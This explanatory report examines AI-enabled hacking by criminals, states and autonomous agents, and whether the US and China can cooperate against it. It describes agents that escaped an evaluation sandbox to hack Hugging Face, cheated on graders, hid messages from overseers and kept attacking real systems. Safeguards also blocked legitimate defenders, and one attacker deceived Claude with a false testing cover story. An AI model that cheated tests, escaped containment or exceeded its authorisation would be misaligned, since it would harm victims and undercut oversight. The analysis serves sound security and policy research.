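# AI-Enabled Hacking as a Shared Threat: Perception and Cooperation Between Rival States

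## What is AI-enabled hacking, and who does it besides governments?

AI-enabled hacking is the use of artificial intelligence to break into computer systems. The AI's role can range from correcting the English in a fraudster's deceptive email to working through a company's network for hours, with or without a person watching. Governments have hacked one another for decades, and criminals have hacked targets of every kind. With AI, hacking takes both groups less effort. AI has also added a new kind of intruder, an AI system that enters someone's computers without any person telling it to.

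Most of the concern is about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time. Their hacking ability is a by-product of their general ability, since a model that writes good software can also write malicious software and find mistakes in other people's code. Access costs only several hundred dollars, according to Kyle Chan's opening essay in Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, a collection by American and Chinese experts. Chan adds that American and Chinese laboratories develop and run the vast majority of the top models. Some companies keep their models on their own servers, where they can watch for misuse and close accounts. Others release open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone can run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, notes that attackers can use these models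 offline, beyond any company's oversight.

An AI agent is a model set up to take many steps toward a goal, using tools such as a browser or a command line. While a chatbot suggests a command for its user to type, an agent runs the command itself and uses the result to produce the next one. "Scaffolding" is the software that connects the model to its tools and keeps it going, and its quality can matter as much as the model's.

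### The stages of an intrusion

Many intrusions depend on a vulnerability, a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use. An exploit is code that uses the flaw. A "zero-day" vulnerability is one that the maker does not yet know about, so no fix exists.

An intruder who wants to extort money from a hospital first looks for a target, by scanning the internet for machines that run out-of-date software or by collecting the names of staff. The intruder then gets in through an exploit or with a password that an employee has typed into a fake login page ("phishing"). The first computer breached, such as a receptionist's, is seldom worth much in itself, so the intruder gathers more passwords and moves from machine to machine until one of them holds the patient records. Specialists call this lateral movement. Finally, the intruder steals the data or does damage, for instance by using ransomware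 to encrypt the records and demanding payment for the key.

AI is good at searching for vulnerabilities and writing code. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the American defence research agency DARPA, one AI system working alone found 77% of the vulnerabilities that the organisers had planted in real software, and some that they had not planted, according to the *International AI Safety Report*. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, has better evidence of what attackers use AI for than a contest can provide. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that the company closed for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Sixty-nine percent of the account holders had used Claude to develop attack tools, mostly malware, and about 65% had used it to disguise code or files from security software. Only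 54 had used it for lateral movement, which means moving through a network after breaking in, so AI was saving these people work mainly before the break-in.

That pattern began to shift in the second half of the year. Requests for help listing the user accounts on a network, which imply that the intruder is already inside, rose by 8.9% from the first half, while phishing-related requests fell by 8.6%. The share of account holders whom Anthropic scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% to 56%. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of this rise, and the sample includes only people whom one company caught and knew enough about to classify.

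The extra ability to do harm that a person or group gains from using AI is usually called uplift. Researchers can measure it by giving some people an AI model and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do the same task. Amateurs gain skill, while professionals mostly gain time, which is valuable because hacking operations run short of skilled people. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* cites research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment on Russia's invasion of Ukraine, where Russian hacking grew cruder within weeks as the initial technical resources ran out. An AI agent that does the work of several operators eases that shortage. An attacker's own expertise is also a poor predictor of how much AI will help. In the Anthropic data, technical sophistication had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the risk score.

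AI helps attackers least when they want to cause physical damage. *SoK* (2026), a survey of threats to critical infrastructure, concludes that AI reduces the expertise an attacker needs at several stages, but that the attacker still needs access to the target and the judgement to run an operation. Attacking industrial equipment also requires knowledge of the particular site. AI therefore helps an extortionist who wants customer records more than a saboteur who wants to stop a turbine. It also helps defenders. The Frontier Model Forum's *The AI Security Landscape* points out that an agent that finds a zero-day vulnerability helps whoever controls the agent. The *International AI Safety Report*, whose evidence ends before December 2025, did not settle whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

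### Four kinds of actor

What separates one kind of hacker from another, for a government trying to respond, is who decided on the attack.

Independent criminals and terrorists are non-state actors, meaning people or groups that no government directs. Suppose three people in a rented flat use an AI agent to break into dental clinics, lock up the patient records and demand payment. No government directs or shelters them, and they keep the money. Terrorists who broke into a water company to frighten a city would also be non-state actors.

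A proxy is a private hacker or group that a government directs, pays or knowingly tolerates. For example, three hackers would be proxies if the police in their country knew about their activities but left them alone, and an intelligence officer occasionally called to name a foreign port he wanted disrupted.

State services are a government's own staff, such as a military unit whose salaried officers spend a year reading a foreign ministry's email. They may use AI as heavily as any criminal, but the operation is still the government's, however much of it is automated. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it judged to be Chinese and state-sponsored had automated 80 to 90% of an espionage campaign, though people still set the campaign's direction.

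Uninstructed AI hacking is an intrusion that an AI agent carries out while working on a task someone gave it, without anyone telling it to hack. For example, a freight company might ask an agent to find out why a supplier's deliveries are late, and the agent, refused access to the supplier's tracking site, might break in through a flaw in the login page. *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* (Cameron, 2026) reports a real and much more serious case. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent running on its models had got out of a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Headlines called the agent "rogue", but Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor quoted in *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), rejected the word, saying that the agent had pursued the task people set it and had cheated.

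### Criminal or proxy?

Independent criminals and proxies are hard to tell apart because a proxy and the state behind it both have reason to hide their relationship. NoName057(16), a group that knocks European websites offline by flooding them with traffic, appeared in March 2022, and most observers took it for a band of pro-Russian volunteers. *2025 Cyber Activity Balance* (Rottinger, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp, 2026) summarises a December 2025 advisory in which the United States and its partners reported that a Russian centre for monitoring young people online, created by the Kremlin, had founded the group. They linked the centre's employees to the attack software and the choice of targets. They also traced another group, Z-Pentest, to hackers who had left an outfit with ties to Russian military intelligence because they thought the funding was too low. It is unclear whether these hackers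 still count as proxies, partly because the definition includes groups that a state only "tolerates".

Chinese state hackers, by contrast, are suspected of posing as criminals. In 2025 a new ransomware group, Warlock, exploited two software flaws before they were publicly disclosed. Only two other groups did so, both linked to the Chinese state, and analysts suspect that Warlock is too. Rottinger and colleagues suggest that these state hackers may use ransomware as a smokescreen, though some also use it to earn money on the side.

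Governments distinguish state hackers from criminals in ways that suit their own interests. American intelligence links Volt Typhoon to the Chinese state and suspects the group of preparing to disrupt infrastructure, but two Chinese reports describe it as an ordinary ransomware gang. Bendiek, Bund and Kerttunen (2024), in *The Attribution Dividend*, found no evidence for the Chinese claim. Ransomware gangs normally announce their break-ins to pressure victims, so it would be unusual for one to stay silent for years, as Volt Typhoon did.

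The American line between criminal groups and governments is also convenient because it could put some proxies on the criminal side. A presidential memorandum issued in August, the White House's *Expanding Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), widens the fight against foreign criminal groups that hack Americans. According to Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations*, it covers any such group that is neither an institutional part of a foreign government nor "wholly operated under a foreign government's direction". If the intelligence agencies cannot show that a group is connected to a government, officials are to presume that it is a legitimate target. A gang that takes a government's money but picks some of its own victims would ordinarily be called a proxy, but it could well count as a criminal group under the memorandum.

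### Attribution

Attribution means working out who carried out a cyberattack and who is responsible for it, and these can be different people. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin (2016) distinguishes tracing an attack to a machine, to the person who operated it, and to the party ultimately to blame. He gives a hypothetical example in which the three are far apart. Somebody attacks a Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman who knows nothing about the attack. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime gang, controls her machine from Greece. The head of the gang is a close friend of an officer in the FSB, Russia's security service. Over dinner two weeks earlier, the officer had told him that something at the San Francisco facility was causing trouble, but had not mentioned hacking.

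Technical evidence, such as network logs and traces of malware, might lead investigators from California to the keyboard in Greece, but it cannot by itself prove that George was using it, since someone may have stolen his password. It can hardly show what was said at the dinner. An order, or a hint that a subordinate takes as an order, may leave no trace on the victim's machines, so investigators must turn to informants, intercepted messages and guesses about motive. Even then, Lin sees a plausible case for blaming Greece, China, the gang or Russia, and no agreed rule for choosing among them. The choice is partly political or, as Rid and Buchanan put it more bluntly in *Attributing Cyber Attacks*, "attribution is what states make of it".

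Investigators can still reach strong conclusions. In 2013 the security company Mandiant tied a long espionage campaign to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army, based on network addresses in Shanghai, keyboard settings, the choice of victims and the unit's recruitment of English speakers with hacking skills. Mandiant was highly confident in the link but acknowledged that another secret, well-funded organisation might have been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates.

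Attributing a cyberattack can take years. Most of the attributions in EuRepoC's *Attribution Tracker*, which draws on a European research database of cyber incidents, came within four months of the start of the attack, but some took 50 months or longer. The quick ones include boasts by the hackers. Official statements and criminal charges tend to come later. Germany, for example, did not formally blame the Russian state group APT28 for an August 2024 intrusion into its air traffic control until 2025. A study by SWP, the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, found that "months, if not years" passed between a cyberattack and the European Union's sanctions for it.

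AI agents will probably make hacking harder to attribute. Csernatoni and Pawlak, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, describe a data leak at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, which revealed that some 17,000 people were running an average of nearly ninety agents each. When so few people run so many agents, it is difficult to trace an action to the person responsible. If an agent acts without instructions, nobody gave the order, although a victim may reasonably blame the company that ran the agent. A foreign government that sees only the intrusion cannot tell at first whether a person ordered it.

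### Threat perception

Governments act before such questions are settled, based on threat perception, meaning their judgement of who or what could harm them, how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) analyses AI as a source of threat under the headings of capability, intent and control. Capability and intent matter most when the threat is a criminal gang. With an uninstructed agent, the worry is about control, because no hostile government or gang is behind it. Threat perception also depends on who a government believes is responsible. It may see a ransomware gang as a problem it shares with its rival if it believes the gang are ordinary criminals, but it will see an attack if it believes the gang is the rival's proxy.

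The governments making these judgements also hack. The United States is a victim of hacking, and the August 2026 memorandum describes sustained campaigns of fraud by foreign gangs against its citizens. But the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Expands Capabilities to Combat Transnational Cyber-Enabled Crime* (2026), a fact sheet on the memorandum, announces American cyber operations against those gangs with the help of private companies. Just Security also cites reports that Anthropic was supporting the National Security Agency in using its unreleased Mythos model for offensive operations. Anthropic and OpenAI, whose products also make hacking easier for everybody else, are American companies. China has the other large group of leading AI laboratories, as well as its own state hackers. The Chinese contributors to the Brookings collection agree with Chan that criminals and terrorists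 with AI endanger both countries. Russia runs hackers and shelters others, but few of the top models are Russian.

The United States and China therefore both have reason to want the gangs weaker. But each also wants the best tools for its own services and the best models for its own companies, and much of what improves those tools and models would also strengthen the gangs. The question is whether the two rivals can act together against hackers whom neither admits to controlling, when each suspects the other of controlling some of them.

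## What harm have criminals and other non-state groups done with AI?

Much of the public evidence on criminal hacking with AI comes from the companies that make the models, because they can read hackers' requests. But they cannot see what the same hackers do with another company's model, may never learn whether a victim paid, and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and presents them as the most notable it found, not as typical. These cases are better evidence of what AI makes possible than of how often criminals use it this way.

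### Four cases

In an earlier case, described in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025), a criminal used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to steal data and threaten to publish it. The thefts may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude looked for exposed systems, collected passwords, moved through the victims' networks and disguised malware. It also read the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and drafted the ransom notes. The criminal chose extortion as the aim and gave Claude a file of preferred methods, along with a false story about authorised security testing. Those instructions suggest the criminal already knew how to carry out such attacks. The ransom demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, but Anthropic gives no figure for payments.

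The later report describes several suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective known for stealing company data in bulk. Their skill was uneven, and one of them exposed a server address and several of their own access credentials. They often did not understand the networks they broke into. They gave Claude a general goal, such as retrieving customer data, and left it to work out how. One affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to roughly 200 of its customers, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another reached thousands of organisations through a different software company. In one break-in, the intruders started with a single stolen login token and gained full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. People still made the extortion demands. A technology provider lost more than a terabyte of data, including millions of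 payment card records. Anthropic does not estimate the financial cost of the damage.

In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking "hacktivist" (someone who hacks for a political cause) working alone chose 42 targets, mainly European political parties, media outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers, and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist used Claude to help develop an exploit for a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. They took about 140,000 records, some of which listed people's political opinions, from a platform for managing political campaigns. They then used AI to build a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people linked to the targeted movement by name. The stolen files also included children's student applications.

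The fourth case began as ordinary extortion. A Russian-speaking criminal who had previously attacked hotel-booking and financial companies took about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for it. The criminal then attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days. They set the limits of each operation, and AI agents searched for weaknesses in parallel, some of them without supervision. The stated goal was access to an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt failed.

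Across its 2026 cases, Anthropic found that people still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to profit from them. They used familiar methods, such as logging in with stolen passwords and attacking unpatched software. AI made the work cheaper, so agents can now try victims that were not worth a skilled person's time before. The hacktivist and the ShinyHunters affiliates also ran some of their attacks on stolen AI accounts, at the account holders' expense. But more automation did not always mean more harm, and a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

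Anthropic also concludes that AI has given criminals the same capabilities as states, and that the automated style of attack it attributed to a state-sponsored group in November 2025 has spread to every kind of hacker it investigated. Its own cases do not quite support the first conclusion. A Russian state group in the same report compromised hotel Wi-Fi suppliers to reach Ukrainian officials and drone makers among the guests, which was a more patient operation than any of the four above.

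The total cost cannot be calculated from these accounts because victims may not have paid the ransoms demanded. None of the four cases caused known physical damage. In the closest case, ShinyHunters affiliates claimed they could control the electric-car chargers an energy company had installed in its customers' homes. Anthropic traced the hacking to its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models and found none involving Mythos or Fable, which are more capable and have more safeguards.

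### What the tests measure

The AI Security Institute, a British government body, has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. In its simpler tests, a model must break into a small practice system and retrieve a hidden "flag". No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025. A year later, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first gave only to selected organisations. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded at the expert-level tasks 73% of the time. Each of these tasks tests one skill, whereas a real intrusion combines many.

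For that reason, the institute also builds simulated networks called "cyber ranges". One of them, The Last Ones, represents a company with about 20 machines. A full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert 20 hours, by the institute's estimate. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. The table combines the institute's results with those in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the institute and its American counterpart.

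| Model | Weights | Average steps completed, of 32 | Full attacks, in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 16 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version (April 2026) | Closed | 22 | 3 |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Open | 11 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | Open | 17 | 1 |
| Best American models at the time of the Kimi K3 test | Closed | 28.5 | 6 to 7 |

The Last Ones is easier to attack than a real company's network. The model starts with access, the designers have planted a route through the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. The institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

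The institute also estimates the longest task that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the figure was doubling every eight months, or growing a little under threefold a year. By February 2026 its estimate of the doubling time was 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. It is hard to tell by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, which made the test too easy for it, and the institute had timed few human experts on those tasks.

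Experts disagree about whether Mythos Preview was a leap. The Frontier Model Forum, which AI developers fund, told Congress in June 2026 that the newest models were on trend. Its evidence included a software-engineering test on which Mythos scored 93%, when researchers had predicted a top score of 87% by early 2026. But Epoch AI, a research organisation, combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them on writing exploits, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of trend. Both could be right if the model was about as good at programming as people expected but unusually good at turning flaws into working attacks.

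In December 2026 the AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a harder range with stronger security and no planted route. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. But the range again had no security team, and an error in the set-up gave the model a head start. The institute had also switched off the model's safeguards, so the result does not show what a member of the public could do with it. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre still took the result as a reason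 for organisations to reassess their resilience at once.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security company Irregular, reports more mixed results from trials on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, roughly two to four times the rates of GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any in the hardest category, "Elite". OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold, which a model can reach by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. SecurityWeek reports that Astra found two zero-day vulnerabilities by itself during OpenAI's testing.

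Scores on hacking evaluations can overstate or understate a model's ability. The AI Security Institute found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations, so a success does not always demonstrate the skill the designers meant to test. It also found that models do better when allowed more computation, so a low score may partly reflect a tight limit on computation.

### How soon cheaper models catch up

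A closed model's safeguards slow criminals down. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick it into helping with hacking, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still succeeds. OpenAI also monitors accounts and restricts those it considers risky. These measures don't stop a criminal who can download a comparable model and run it privately.

In July 2026 the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a similar estimate for the newer GLM-5.3, based on Epoch AI's index of hacking tests. Open-weight models are also cheaper. A long run on a cyber range cost about $85 with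 Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek's model did not get as far as the others. The open-weight models' safeguards hardly interfered with the institute's tests.

A model that has caught up on average can still lag in particular skills. In the joint British and American test, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was given 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It never turned one into an exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the best models did so for an average of 20.

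Moonshot's next model closed much of that gap on simulated networks. The company released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published its weights in November. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the model matched the approximate performance of Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three new ranges with stronger security. Neither model finished the hardest range. Martin (2026) reports in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack cost about $42 and that the model refused nothing. Anthropic had expected many other companies to build Mythos-class models within six to twelve months, according to SC Magazine UK. The Kimi weights came out seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

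Criminals may not need the best model. In the 2026 cases, hackers reached thousands of organisations with models below Anthropic's top tier. Researchers are increasingly concerned about cheaper, more efficient models, according to *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026).

### Do defenders gain as much?

The case for optimism is that defenders can use the same models, and can use them first. A company can search its own code before selling it, and one repair protects everyone who installs it. AI was already finding many flaws in 2025. The company XBOW reported more than 1,000 in a few months, according to *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (Adkins, Evron and Schneier, 2025). The Frontier Model Forum told Congress that Google's Big Sleep agent had found about 20 zero-day vulnerabilities in widely used open-source software. Models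 have improved greatly since then. They can also write and test repairs and sort through security alerts, which especially helps organisations with few specialists. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American think tank CSIS, argues that AI could transform US cyber defences if government and industry act quickly. Defenders have some months to act before open-weight models catch up.

But these figures are for flaws found, and a flaw remains dangerous until someone writes a fix and the organisations that use the software install it. Using AI to look for flaws can also hinder that work. The volunteers behind cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reported flaws because they were swamped with low-quality AI-generated reports, according to Just Security. Public information about a flaw also helps attackers as well as defenders. Adkins and colleagues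 cite a research team that quickly reproduced hundreds of vulnerabilities from such information, and argue that defenders can no longer count on having time to patch.

Hospitals and utilities are in the weakest position. Suppose a town's water company runs an old control system whose maker no longer issues updates. An intruder who uses an AI model to find a flaw in the system could exploit it the same day, but the company may have to replace the system to be safe. CSIS acknowledges that AI defences still get their best results in pilots and controlled settings, and it expects a period of severe vulnerability before organisations adopt them widely. It wants Congress to pay for repairs at local utilities and small businesses. Poorer countries have the same old systems and less money, so their governments will presumably take longer to fix them.

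Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Many have found that frontier models refuse their requests, because testing a system's security looks much like attacking it. OpenAI responded in August by offering vetted defenders a more permissive version of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), but criminals can use open-weight models without vetting.

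The Last Ones and Zero Energy cannot show whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, because nobody was defending either network. On the evidence so far, large software companies probably benefit, since they control their own code and can fix it quickly. Small organisations that depend on other people's software are likely to be worse off for some years, and AI has made them worth attacking.

### Victims in common

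Rival countries share some of this exposure because they use the same software. Chrome and WordPress have users in the United States, China and Russia, so a flaw in either exposes people in all three countries. Attacks through suppliers can spread the damage further. When the ShinyHunters affiliates robbed thousands of organisations through one software company, they did not need to know the victims' nationalities. The airline whose systems they entered held records on tens of millions of passengers, and airline passengers come from many countries.

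There is also direct evidence that the same hackers can threaten both China and other countries. Anthropic traced one operation to Chinese speakers who probably lived in Changsha, two of them undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. Their AI agents looked for unknown flaws in security products, collected public material from American military websites and examined government networks in the Middle East, Europe and Southeast Asia. The group targeted about fifty organisations, including more than a dozen Chinese companies, but Anthropic found that its members did hands-on work only against victims inside China.

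Anthropic calls the operation espionage, and some of what the agents collected matched the interests of Chinese intelligence, but this does not establish that any government directed the students. If they were working for the state, their attacks on Chinese companies are hard to explain, unless they were practising or making money on the side.

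## What happens when an AI system hacks without being told to?

In July 2026 several hundred AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and datasets for researchers. Nobody had intended the break-in, unlike in the cases of the extortionists, the hacktivist and the students in Changsha. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack practice software in a closed environment, and the agents left that environment to cheat on the test.

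### The break-in at Hugging Face

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which were impossible. OpenAI ran the test with reduced safeguards to measure the most its models could do. An experimental model that OpenAI never planned to release caused most of the trouble, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

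OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them discovered a way to leave one another messages, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), an inquiry by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. These agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

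The agents got onto the public internet on July 8. Two days later one of them found 14 sets of Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and shared them with the others. From July 11 to 13, according to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, obtained credentials for its internal systems and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, blamed an autonomous system of AI agents but could not name the model behind it, and said that the company had informed law enforcement. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. An alert on OpenAI's network on July 19 led its staff to the agents, and on July 20, nine days after the break-in began, the two companies realised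 they were looking at the same stolen credentials. OpenAI told the public on July 21.

At that point, OpenAI (2026) believed the models had been after the solutions to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that the models were mainly after clues about how the test was scored. Most of the agents had already obtained the right flag by cheating, but in their recorded reasoning they assumed that a grader would also check how they got it. OpenAI's grader did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Some agents noted that their actions were "arguably unauthorized" and continued anyway.

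OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 26, 2026) calls the incident a "warning shot". It blames a habit of cheating that training had reinforced, persistence on tasks that looked impossible, unauthorised communication, and a tendency to adopt goals from other agents. The independent inquiry supports much of this, but its investigators spent only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at July 7 to 13, and relied on AI agents to read much of the material. They did not check OpenAI's report, so the account of May and June rests largely on the company's word.

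### Other incidents in 2026

OpenAI agents had already misused somebody else's website that spring. In *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, Seetharaman and Satter reported in September that researchers had found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers. From May, the agents had used it as a message board to share ways to cheat on tasks and get around restrictions. When the moderator began deleting pages in June, the agents made backups. OpenAI had known for weeks without disclosing it. Most of this was misuse rather than a break-in, because visitors to a wiki may edit it. But the agents also tried to tamper with the site itself, which the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik called a hacking attempt, though OpenAI disputed that.

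On June 18 an OpenAI agent that was researching public spending on medicines got into an Australian government portal run by the agency Services Australia, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). It did not reach individuals' medical records, but The Information's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government, Prime Minister Says* reports that it obtained some non-public data. The government learned of the breach almost three months later, and OpenAI apologised for the delay, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, published a notice about the Hugging Face incident five weeks after the breach of its own government, which it had not yet been told about.

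The Australian agent was not taking a hacking test. The research laboratory Transluce found three more hacking attempts by agents doing routine data collection, aimed at another Australian health website, a university library and a public data site. Slashdot's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Tried to Breach Government Site in May* (2026) quotes Transluce's finding that the agents tried hacking techniques when ordinary requests failed. Transluce found no evidence that these three attempts succeeded.

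OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports six runs in which Claude broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Claude Opus 4.7 continued its attack in all four of its runs even after recognising in its reasoning that the target was real. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran, and then used credentials it had stolen from a security company. A newer model stopped by itself once it concluded that its target was real, though later than Anthropic would have liked. Neither of the two victims Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything.

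Britain's AI Security Institute had similar trouble that same week. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges, in a report quoted by the programmer Willison (2026). Some of the actions were aimed at real people and organisations, but none succeeded. Most came from an agent running on Mythos 5, according to Scientific American.

### A Chinese model investigates

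Hugging Face needed to work out quickly what the intruder had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. It first tried paid frontier models hosted by their makers, including one from a leading American company, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026). The log was full of real attack commands, so the providers' safeguards blocked it, as they have blocked many other defenders. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and none of the stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face, an American company, did not yet know that the models behind the attack were also American.

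*What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (Sherman, 2026), published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argues that the incident undermines a zero-sum view of AI security. Sherman accepts that Chinese models may contain hidden backdoors and may undercut American companies. But if Washington had banned them for those reasons, Hugging Face would have had only the models that refused to help. He wants officials to stop treating a model's nationality as a measure of its safety and to judge models by how well they do practical security work, using tests that experienced practitioners help design.

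This is a good argument against a blanket ban. It is weaker evidence that the two governments can cooperate, because neither government acted. Z.ai had already published the model, and Hugging Face didn't need permission to use it. American officials might also conclude that their own companies should make exceptions for defenders. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security users after the attack.

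### Why rivals might treat it differently from crime

A government can use a ransomware gang on its territory by hiring it or by leaving it alone while it robs foreigners. But a government seems unlikely to gain anything from an AI agent that breaks into a foreign health portal to look up spending on medicines, because the government did not choose the target, cannot steer the agent and may be held responsible for the damage.

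Future incidents may come from laboratories in more than one country. All the break-ins described above involved American models, and Khalid, in *U.S.-China AI Security Talks Need Shared Rules Not Grievances* (2026), points out that no Chinese model, laboratory or engineer was involved in the wiki or Hugging Face episodes. But OpenAI expects many other models to be as capable soon, and it regards cheating of this kind as a problem in all current frontier models. The best Chinese models are only months behind. The United States and China could therefore each be the victim of one incident and host the laboratory responsible for another.

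The greatest danger of uninstructed hacking between rivals is that the victim may mistake it for a state attack. Suppose an agent being tested by a laboratory in Hangzhou breaks into the company that runs scheduling software for an American port. Investigators find traffic from China, an exploit for an unknown flaw, stolen credentials and no ransom note, and they suspect Chinese intelligence. Beijing truthfully says that it knows nothing, but it would say the same if its own hackers were responsible. The laboratory's logs could clear up the matter, but the laboratory may not have checked them yet. OpenAI and Hugging Face connected their two investigations within about a day of OpenAI's alert, but they were American companies with an existing business relationship.

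A mistake like this could have serious consequences. Just Security notes that decades of hacking between rival states have rarely led to serious escalation, partly because human operators calibrated their operations carefully. An agent trying to raise its test score does not consider how a foreign government will react. Khalid, writing just before the US-China talks on AI that September, proposed that the two sides agree on what each should do when an autonomous system does something neither ordered. Such an agreement would require a way for each side to warn the other and a reason to believe the warnings it receives.

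Convincing a rival that an agent acted on its own may be the harder part. A government caught spying could falsely blame a runaway agent, so its rival might dismiss that explanation even when it is true. Governments also run their own agents. If one of the British institute's agents had broken into a foreign company, the victim could have correctly traced the attack to the British state and still mistaken it for a deliberate one. Even if no government wants such accidents, some will want to hide them. A military service that lost control of an agent would be less willing than the institute to explain what happened.

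### Is it just negligence?

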